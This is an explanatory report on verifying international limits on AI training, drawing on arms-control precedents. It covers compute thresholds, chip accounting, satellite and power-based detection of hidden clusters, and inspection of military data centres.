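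Nuclear risk reduction centres only exchange notifications, such as advance notice of a missile launch, and do not investigate anything. Under a 1987 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union opened one in Washington and one in Moscow. Messages arrive quickly and in an agreed form, so officers who detect a launch can compare it with what the other side has announced. The expiry of New START in February 2026 ended the duty to send many of these messages.

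On the day the treaty expired, the United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level military contact, suspended since the autumn of 2021. gCaptain's *Military meeting with Russia and Ukraine* (2026) reports that the American commander in Europe would have a direct line to the chief of the Russian general staff. The Moscow Times' *The US and Russian Militaries Are Talking Again* (2026) illustrates why such contact can matter with an incident from April 1945, when Soviet troops on the Elbe fired at an American patrol by mistake and its lieutenant had to find a Russian-speaking prisoner to convince them that his men were not Germans. But the channel had closed months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, just as questions about Russian troop movements were becoming urgent. The missions in Germany were harder to cut off, because each side had people and premises on the other's territory.

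### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union used direct contact between experts to deal with a measurement dispute. It concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which set a limit of 150 kilotons, and a companion treaty of 1976 that applied the same limit to peaceful explosions. Neither government had ratified them, but van der Vink and Paine note in a history of the negotiations that both had observed them since 1977.

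The original plan was to measure Soviet tests from a distance with seismographs. Seismologists relate the magnitude of a tremor, *m*, to the explosion's yield, *Y*, by a formula such as

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

The value of *a* depends on the local rock. Evernden and Marsh (1987) explain that American scientists had derived the relationship at the Nevada test site, where they knew the yields, but that geological differences made Soviet explosions produce larger seismic waves for the same yield. If *b* is 0.75 and *a* is 0.3 higher at the Soviet site, using the Nevada formula would overestimate Soviet yields by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and a lawful 100-kiloton test would look like a 250-kiloton violation.

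The Reagan administration wanted to measure every Soviet test above 50 kilotons on site with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into the ground near the explosive and calculate the yield from how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. *Test ban compliance*, an article in Science, argued for this method because distant seismographs were, in its view, not accurate enough for effective verification. Van der Vink and Paine disagree, arguing that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty in seismic measurements so that the United States could continue testing.

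Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, and proposed a practical comparison. The United States exploded a device in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union exploded one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. According to a paper posted by the Federation of American Scientists, each side measured both explosions with its own version of the cable method. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) used seismic records and existing curves to estimate the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons, well below the treaty limit.

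The experiment went further than ordinary liaison because each team had an agreed right to measure a particular explosion. It let the two sides compare instruments, work out how foreign technicians could operate at a secret site, and see what the measurements would reveal. It did not test compliance, because the host had chosen the explosion and prepared it for visitors.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the Joint Verification Experiment with leading to the test ban treaty's ratification on 11 December 1990. Improved relations under Gorbachev deserve part of the credit, because they made the experiment possible. If van der Vink and Paine are right, the experiment removed a political excuse as much as a technical obstacle. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, Viktor Mikhailov,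 who led the Soviet delegation in Nevada, thought the main result was personal contact with American physicists. In their 2026 essay on AI verification, Panda and McKeon propose an exchange of verification experts.

### Can liaison replace disclosure?

Liaison officers who talk to the other side every day and travel widely are good at explaining events that would otherwise look threatening, so it may seem unnecessary for either side to declare its forces or admit inspectors. Suppose a government sees a neighbour's troops moving and puts the chance of an attack at 15 per cent. Its liaison officers ask for an explanation and check what they can. If an innocent neighbour would pass this check 80 per cent of the time and an attacker 30 per cent, passing lowers the estimate to about 6 per cent.

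The benefit comes from being able to check the answer. If an attacker could give an equally convincing answer, the estimate would stay at 15 per cent. A telephone call alone is therefore of little use against a state that calls its invasion force an unannounced exercise. Officers who can drive past the barracks and railway sidings make that lie harder to sustain.

Liaison is much less effective at finding something that a host has carefully hidden. If a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a banned weapon exists, and its liaison officers would have a 10 per cent chance of noticing it, finding nothing lowers that estimate only to about 18 per cent. The missions did find new tanks and missiles, but mostly because the Soviet army had to move them through open country or left papers lying about. These discoveries also came from the spying that caused conflict between the missions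 and their hosts.

Disclosure also gives observers figures to compare with what they see. The Western missions spent decades working out which Soviet units were in East Germany and what equipment they had, because no treaty required Moscow to disclose it. The missions closed on 2 October 1990, the day before German reunification. The CFE Treaty, signed seven weeks later, required governments to declare this information and let inspectors check it. The parties could hardly have negotiated an end to the naval infantry dispute without those declared numbers.

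## Small and undeclared AI computing clusters

An agreement to limit AI training has to set how many chips someone can own without declaring them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an answer in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a full draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people until developers know how to build it safely. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would coordinate monitoring.

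The draft's rules depend on how much computation a training run uses:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval or oversight.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance and let monitors review the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- For further training of a model that already exists when the agreement starts, the ban begins at 10²³ FLOP.

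Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the ban's threshold slightly below the training scale of strong models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴. They set a lower limit on further training because developers have released many of these models openly and cannot recall them.

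Monitors cannot see a training run from outside, so the draft also regulates the hardware. Any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that monitors can inspect. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, are joined by a fast connection, or work on the same task. Smaller groups are exempt. In mid-2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the exemption covers nearly all hobbyists and many small laboratories.

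Owners may not network exempt chips into a larger cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for banned training. Governments must make reasonable efforts to watch chip sales for signs of new clusters. Nuclear safeguards limit the total amount of exempt plutonium in a country, but the draft sets no such limit on exempt chips. A country with 1,000 exempt clusters of 16 chips would lawfully have 16,000 H100-equivalents outside monitoring. If those chips could work together efficiently, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day. Scher and colleagues do not expect many loose chips to remain once governments have catalogued the larger clusters. If they are right, a national ceiling would be a small burden and would give monitors a figure to check.

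The technical body could also grant carve-outs for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that its director-general considers safe. The United States or China could veto any carve-out. A carve-out could allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or make approval the normal outcome for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴. Monitors would know about these runs, unlike work on an exempt cluster, but they would find it hard to tell whether a very large model for driving cars had also gained the general abilities that the treaty is meant to prevent.

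### How long a training run takes

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer uses 8-bit numbers and gets half the chip's maximum speed, which again gives about 989 trillion operations a second. Sixteen chips then perform 16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶, operations a second. The time they need is

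10²² / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63.2 million seconds, or 2 years.

Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. A developer who used 16-bit numbers at half the maximum speed would need about two weeks and four years. The table applies the faster speed to clusters of other sizes and adds the deadline for governments to register them under the draft's staged plan.

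| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Planned registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | Never |

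For most cluster sizes, governments would register a cluster at about the time it could finish its first banned run. The plan would take longer than the 120 days that the treaty text gives governments to find and list every cluster above 16 chips.

The exemption still limits the training of dangerous new models reasonably well. An owner of 16 chips can pass 10²² FLOP in a week without approval. This would be a violation but probably not a dangerous one, since models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would require running the chips continuously for two years, and the hardware ages quickly.

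The 16-chip exemption works less well against further training of existing models, because 16 chips can reach the limit of 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. That training could start from a released model that took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to create. Memory would be an obstacle with the largest models, since training a model takes much more memory than running it, but many useful models are smaller. Scher and colleagues mention that the exemption might have to fall to eight chips, which would increase the time needed to reach the limit to about 21 weeks.

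### When the same ability needs less computing each year

These times assume that a given ability always takes the same amount of computation. In the past, better algorithms have reduced the amount about threefold a year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use. If an ability takes *F* operations today, then after *t* years it takes

*F* / 3ᵗ

The table starts with an ability that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column shows how small the exemption would have to become to keep the owner of an exempt cluster two years away from that ability.

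| Years from now | Computation needed | Time on 16 H100s | Exemption with the same effect as 16 chips today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days | 0.07 |

After about two and a half years, the safe exemption would be a single H100. After a little more than four years, training a model to have the ability would take less than 10²² FLOP, so developers could do it without approval.

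Even today, the owner of 16 chips could finish training in about 20 months instead of two years by waiting about nine months for better algorithms and then training for 11.

The threefold rate is an average, and a single advance can bring a larger drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold by itself. AI systems that do AI research could also speed up the decline. If the necessary computation fell ninefold each year, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in about two years.

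The draft would restrict the research itself, prohibiting work that makes general AI more capable or that undermines verification. If this slowed the yearly fall to a factor of 1.5, the same decline from 10²⁴ to 10²² would take about 11 years. Scher and colleagues recognise that banning research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that without a ban, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try. A government that rejects limits on research can still sign an agreement with a 16-chip exemption, but it should expect the exemption to be safe for only a few years.

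Somebody would also have to keep lowering the thresholds. In an emergency the director-general could change them at once, but only for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree. Either country could therefore keep an exemption that had become too generous by refusing, much as Saudi Arabia kept its original small quantities protocol until it chose to give it up.

### The American export rule of November 2026

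A rule with a much higher threshold, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. This unilateral American export control covers advanced chips in data centres abroad that remotely supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Anyone who knowingly exports chips to such a data centre needs a licence, which the bureau considers case by case.

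*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s, or 47 times the exemption in the draft treaty. At the speed used above, 758 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in less than four hours and 10²⁴ in about 15 days.

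The two thresholds have different aims. The export rule is meant to make it harder for Chinese companies to train and run advanced models on rented American chips, but it does not ban any particular training run. WilmerHale notes that an earlier rule, which the government never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence under an exception for low-volume orders. The new rule removed that exception, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

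Like the draft treaty, the export rule has to define what counts as one cluster. It adds up the capacity of data centres only if they share resources and work as a unit. The Vienna Document similarly counts troops in military exercises together only if they train under one command. In both cases, an outsider has to find out how the parts are connected before judging whether the total exceeds the limit.

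The rule also applies if a data centre changes customers after the chips arrive. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this counts as a new transfer and can require a licence even if the holder of the chips had no part in the original export. An AI treaty would need a similar clause, because a new network connection can turn an exempt cluster into a covered one without anyone buying or moving a chip.

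An exemption covers commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop or posts on social media. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies it by saying these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". To qualify, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things to users, and must not generate new content. The exporter must also report the arrangement to the bureau.

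This carve-out depends on what the chips are doing, which is hard to tell from outside, and the same hardware could do other work. The bureau relies mainly on records. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters should keep evidence of how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before sending anything. Commercial data centres need more chips, so they have a strong reason to cooperate. A government that already has enough chips for a secret training programme would have little to lose by keeping false records.

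It is also uncertain how much of the rule would survive a court challenge. WilmerHale notes that the bureau used to say its rules did not cover selling computing power as a service, and that Congress has not passed a bill that would have explicitly given the bureau authority over such sales.

### Exempt and undeclared clusters

Small clusters and hidden clusters are different problems, though people sometimes treat them as the same. An exempt cluster is small enough that its owner has no duty to declare it. An undeclared cluster is above the limit, and its owner has broken the agreement by leaving it off the register. Under the draft treaty, a university with 12 H100s does not have to report them, but a university that has 40 and forgets to report them has violated the treaty, even if nobody ever switched them on.

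Finding an undeclared cluster proves a violation immediately, as finding an SS-20 would have done under the INF Treaty, but finding an exempt cluster reveals nothing about compliance unless monitors can also learn what it has been used to train. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so the accuser does not have to prove intent. This presumption seems too harsh for a university that forgot to declare its cluster, but it would be useful against a government that claimed its secret cluster was for weather forecasting.

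A low exemption makes more clusters illegal without making them easier to find. Scher and colleagues expect that monitors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters below 100 could be quite difficult to find. Most of the danger thus comes from clusters that are well above the exemption but that monitors might still miss. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP 60 times faster than an exempt one.

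Raising the exemption would reduce the number of clusters that monitors have to look for, but it would allow more computing that nobody checks. Two other proposals from 2025 would exempt larger clusters. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence for clusters above the equivalent of about 100 H100s. *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, sets the threshold at about 1,000. Both would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the draft treaty. An unlicensed cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 32 years to reach that limit.

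### What chip accounting can rule out

*How to Catch a GPU*, a study from the Existential Risk Observatory (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), identifies three tasks for a regime covering AI chips: stopping misuse of the chips it monitors, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. The study concludes that the third task would be the first to fail as thresholds fall, because smaller hidden clusters leave fewer traces. The other two tasks depend less on the threshold, since monitors check declared chips individually and new chips come from a few factories.

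Chip accounting sets an upper limit on what could be hidden. Monitors start with the number of chips that factories have made and subtract those they have found or seen destroyed. The largest possible hidden cluster contains all the rest:

largest hidden cluster ≤ chips made − chips found − chips destroyed

Koopmanschap and Barten use a 2025 dataset in which the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The totals are presumably higher now because factories have kept making chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million and leave about a million unaccounted for, which would be their rough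 limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The limit depends on the assumption that a chip with a known owner is not in a hidden cluster. But monitors can know which company bought a chip without knowing where it is, and Epoch AI had located facilities holding only about 15 per cent of the total. By the strictest standard, more than 17 million chips had no confirmed location. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large facilities, so inspectors with access to company records should do much better. Even so, a government could build a secret cluster from chips with a known owner, including chips it owns itself.

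Even a limit of a million chips is far too loose for the draft treaty. A million H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 minutes. To be sure that no hidden cluster could do so within a year, monitors would have to account for all but about 32 H100s, which is fewer than two in every million chips. No count of this kind is that exact. An error of just 1 per cent in the estimate of total production would be about 200,000 chips.

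A ban on training above 10²⁷ FLOP is much easier to verify through chip accounting than one at 10²⁴, because a million hidden H100s would need 12 days to reach 10²⁷ and 10,000 would need more than three years. Scher and colleagues chose the lower figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous. Both positions are reasonable, but they conflict, and falling computing needs make the conflict worse. If those needs fall threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP now would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years.

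Smuggling makes the count less certain. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Sales records would show the first buyer of these chips but not who has them now. A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to be able to report their location. According to an advisory on Mondaq, a House committee approved the bill in 2026, and the Senate's annual defence bill included a version of it. Location tracking could help against smugglers, but Scher and colleagues doubt that the security of current chips would withstand a determined government.

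If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock could not grow after the agreement took effect. Monitors would then be looking for a fixed number of ageing chips. American analysts faced a similar problem with missiles that Moscow might have hidden before START. Those missiles became less useful every year, but old chips may not, because better algorithms let the same chips do more. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a hidden cluster becomes more capable as long as more than a third of its chips survive each year.

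### What satellites can find

Chips use a lot of electricity and give off most of it as heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten assume slightly less per chip, about 10 megawatts for 10,000 chips, and conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above that size if nobody has tried to hide them.

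Cooling equipment is the main clue to an undeclared cluster. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs a cooling plant that would look out of place on an ordinary building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles what a hospital or hotel might have. A cluster of 100 fits in a shipping container and does not look distinctive from outside.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from a single test of software that classifies satellite images. The software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four buildings are too few to show that smaller sites are undetectable, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. They also say that nobody can be fully confident of finding even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips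 if its owner is actively hiding it, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

Electricity records are similarly limited as a way to find small clusters. A steady demand of 10 megawatts stands out to a power company, but it could also come from a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. A demand of 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, is typical of millions of commercial customers.

Legitimate data centres are also more numerous at smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If inspectors can visit 100 randomly chosen sites a year, they have a 20 per cent chance of visiting the one with a hidden cluster when there are 500 candidates, but only a 0.5 per cent chance when there are 20,000.

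A larger cluster can finish a banned training run sooner, which gives monitors less time to find it. Suppose monitors have a 50 per cent chance of finding a given cluster within a year, spread evenly over the year. A cluster of 1,000 chips that starts a banned run at once would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, and monitors would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding it before then. A cluster of 100 chips would need 117 days, which raises the chance to 20 per cent. Monitors may also detect a cluster while its owner is building it, so the larger one would be at risk of detection for longer than 12 days. Finding a cluster after the run would still expose the violation, but the owner could already have copied the trained model elsewhere.

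Newer chips would weaken detection further. Scher and Thiergart note that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. The computation needed for a given ability also falls threefold a year, so the power needed falls almost fivefold. A project that would require 10 megawatts today would require about 2 next year, well below what satellites have reliably detected. But a hidden cluster benefits from more efficient chips only if its operators can obtain them, which is a strong reason to track chip production even if some existing chips are never found.

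### Suppliers, intelligence and whistleblowers

Smaller clusters are hard to detect by satellite, so monitors would need information from people and companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests examining data-centre suppliers' public and private disclosures. A data centre needs many specialised components besides chips, and orders for them may reveal a project missing from the chip records. The paper also proposes adopting an IAEA practice in which inspectors compare a building with its declared design to check for undeclared rooms.

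Scher and Thiergart add spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews, and think governments could start using these within a year. Building and running a data centre involves engineers, cooling technicians, equipment sellers and AI researchers, any of whom might talk. The draft treaty would protect and reward people who report violations. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would sign such a treaty only if many people were worried about AI, and that some of them would be working on any secret project.

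They rate whistleblower programmes as very useful to foreign monitors for clusters of every size down to 16 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten are more doubtful about the smallest sites, because these employ fewer people and attract less attention. A simple calculation supports their doubts. If each employee independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a secret project in a year, the chance of exposure is 87 per cent for a project with 200 staff and about 10 per cent for one with ten. These figures are probably too high for a government project, which would choose its staff for loyalty and could threaten them. Even at these rates, a year without reports would greatly lower suspicion of the larger project but barely change suspicion of the smaller one.

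Small clusters may be easier to trace through the researchers who use them. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. An agency could keep track of many of them and notice if several left their jobs without explanation. Interviews might also reveal work on better training methods, which would make both exempt and undeclared clusters more dangerous. This approach would intrude on people who had done nothing wrong, and it would become less effective if AI systems took over much of the research.

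## Military and other sensitive AI data centres

Unlike small clusters, large military data centres are usually easy to find, but inspectors would struggle to get inside. A rival can photograph the building and estimate its power supply, but the host has good reasons to keep foreign inspectors away from computers that hold intelligence reports and war plans. Those computers could also run the training that the rival most fears. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, 50,000 H100s would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six hours, and 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in some other proposals, in about eight months.

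### Laws that already leave out military AI

A government that wanted to exempt its military computers could point to existing law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sets rules for AI products, does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*). The exemption applies equally to private contractors and armies. The official reasons, printed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, are that national security is each member state's responsibility and that international law is better suited to military matters.

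Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers systems with both military and civilian uses. Verfassungsblog adds that other laws may narrow the exclusion further, and that officials will struggle to distinguish national security from ordinary public security.

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has a broader exclusion in its convention on AI. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though it must still respect international law. National defence is outside the convention altogether, as underground nuclear tests were outside the 1963 test ban. The convention also excludes most research on systems not yet available for use. A secret military training run could therefore fall under all three exclusions.

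These exclusions do limited damage to the laws that contain them. A government can protect job applicants from unfair hiring software whether or not the same rules apply to its army. A limit on AI training is easier to undermine, because a single large run in an exempt data centre could produce the model that the limit was meant to prevent.

### Three designs

Exempting military data centres entirely is the simplest approach, and generals would probably prefer it. But it would also encourage governments to reassign civilian clusters to their armed forces, much as Moscow reassigned army divisions to its navy to avoid the CFE Treaty's limits.

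A cap on the number of exempt chips would help only if the limit on training were high. For a state's exempt chips to need a year to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap would have to be about 32 H100s for the whole country, too few to be of much use to a modern army. With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the cap could be about 32,000. But if better algorithms cut the necessary computation threefold a year, then a year later those chips could train an equally capable model in four months. Monitors would also have to know how many chips were in the closed buildings, which they could learn only by tracking deliveries.

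Scher and colleagues choose differentiated verification instead. Under Article VII of their draft, every cluster above 16 H100s stays under continuous monitoring, but the treaty's technical body adapts the methods to how likely each site is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. A secret site might have fewer foreign visitors, stricter rules for them, and more automated checks. If the technical body decides it cannot verify a site well enough, the owner must switch the chips off and let monitors confirm that they stay off.

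The automated checks are the least developed part of the system. Scher and colleagues think that owners could probably bypass remote monitoring on current chips, and that secure versions would take another two to five years to develop. Until then, a site would have to either admit inspectors or switch off its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. Armed forces, however, would want technology to replace physical access from the day the agreement took effect.

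Limiting what the chips can do may work sooner. Chips must exchange far more data during training than during inference, when they run a finished model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry text for users but not the data that a large shared training run needs. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any files, but they would have to enter the room and make sure nobody rewired it later. However, a group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in about three months, so the draft treaty would need smaller groups.

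Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different rules for different sites might look unfair and so weaken support for the agreement. A country that did most of its AI work in military buildings would have most of its chips under the lighter rules.

A third design separates AI chips from military sites. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists this as a best practice where possible. An air force could own or rent chips in an ordinary data centre and use them over an encrypted link, as many companies already do. Inspectors would then visit the data centre and have no reason to see an airbase. The draft treaty has a similar rule that states should avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers. It cites START I, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier.

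Separating the data centre from the base hides the base from inspectors, but the data centre's computers still hold military data. Separation also does not suit ships, aircraft or field headquarters that cannot depend on a link to a distant data centre. The draft's 16-chip exemption might cover some of their needs. For weapons with AI on board, Harack and colleagues expect that even five years of serious effort would allow only limited verification.

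Defence ministries might also object to gathering chips in a few known places, because an enemy could destroy chips that an army relied on in wartime. Scher and colleagues count this vulnerability as an advantage, since other states could more easily disable the chips if their owner broke the agreement. The draft would even permit military strikes as a last resort.

Even so, separation seems the best of the three designs wherever an army can accept it, because it removes most of the conflict between inspection and military secrecy. Differentiated verification could then apply to the remaining sites. Monitors would still need a way to confirm that a base supposedly without AI chips had none.

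### Six layers of evidence

If foreign inspectors can spend little time at a military site, other evidence has to make up for the limited access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent sources of evidence, which it calls layers. The last column of the table shows how each might work at a military site.

| Layer | Possible evidence | Likely difficulty at a military site |
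|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what each chip has done | Each side may suspect the supplier or the other side of tampering |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, compared with declared work | The taps handle the secrets themselves |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements | Checking the readings in detail means re-running secret work on trusted computers |
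| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | The host chooses staff for loyalty and can punish them severely |
| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | The host may forbid questions about secret work |
| National intelligence | Intercepts, hacking and human sources | The state that collects it may be unable to show it to others |

The paper argues that each layer could verify compliance by itself if governments built it fully. If six independent layers each had a 40 per cent chance of revealing a violation, together they would have a 95 per cent chance. If staff at a military site would not talk and the host refused interviews, the other four would have an 87 per cent chance. If the three technical layers were not ready either, only intelligence would remain, with its 40 per cent chance. According to the paper, owners could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make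 substantial progress on them.

It also considers only the use of thousands of chips over several months. That scope fits a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP better than one of 10²⁴, which a large cluster could pass within a day, before monitors had read that day's logs. Under the lower limit, monitors would probably detect a banned run at a large site too late, so they would have to prevent it, for example with slow connections.

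Harack and colleagues designed their proposals to cover secret sites, assuming that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for sensitive work and that a treaty might have to regulate this work in detail. Under one scheme, governments would install simple verification hardware in each data centre and build a separate data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted. The trusted centre would check secret records without revealing their contents, much as an information barrier does for a warhead. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after about five years of serious effort.

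Building the trusted centre may be the hardest part. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". An army would have to send records of its most secret work to a building its rival had helped to design. The army might agree more readily if the centre were in its own country, but then the rival would worry about tampering.

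### Recording a cluster's outside traffic

A trusted centre needs records that the host cannot rewrite. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes creating them with a gateway device on the cables that connect a cluster to the outside world. The device would compute a hash of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data itself.

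The other side receives only the hashes, while the host keeps the data. Later, an auditor picks some hashes and asks the host to send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility checks that the data match the hashes, then re-runs the declared work to see whether it produces the same output. If the host has misreported a fraction *f* of its records, the chance that *k* random checks will include at least one of them is

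1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

An auditor who makes 3,200 checks has a 96 per cent chance of catching a host that has misreported one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much traffic the cluster handles.

The design also protects the host. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, lets the host see everything the device sends to the other side. The host can compute the same hashes and confirm that no secrets leave with them. Neither side has to trust a processor the other built.

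Monitoring the gateway cannot reveal what happens inside the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving unnoticed, and they suggest more taps between the chips to examine the work itself. The method suits a monitored area that contains only the chips, because analysts outside it could not use a secret model without creating traffic at the gateway. If analysts worked inside it, the results might never pass through the gateway. Someone would also have to watch the building for connections that bypass the gateway.

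No one has yet used the device to verify an agreement. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration version in a few months. They had commercial chatbots in mind, and their plan requires the host to store all the recorded traffic for as long as the agreement demands. An intelligence agency would therefore have to keep a large archive of secrets that it might otherwise have deleted, and foreign spies would want to steal it. Re-running AI work exactly is another unsolved problem, because the same model can give slightly different results on the same input.

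### Measuring electrical power

Monitors can attach a power meter to an existing building, and it reveals less than a network tap. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. This rhythm drifts as parts overheat or slow down. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used a method from sonar that can follow a drifting signal.

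The method was tested on simulated five-minute recordings from a data centre where one job accounted for 90 per cent of the AI equipment's peak power and eight smaller training jobs ran in the background. The main job was training in 200 recordings and inference in another 200. With the alarm set to go off for 1 per cent of the inference recordings, the method detected 96 to 100 per cent of the training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent.

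A 1 per cent false-alarm rate is too high for constant monitoring, because an innocent site tested every five minutes would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined each day's results into a stricter test, which raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days. When they simulated operators who disguised their training, the stricter test caught 87 per cent of runs within a day, even with the most effective disguise they tried. In a small experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train an equally good model.

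These results come from a simulation, and the researchers have not checked its model of inference against real measurements. The method detects a rhythm, so it may also react to other equipment that cycles about once a second. It looks only for training in which all the chips move through each step together. It does not measure the size of a run, so an alarm would prove little at a military site allowed to do some training.

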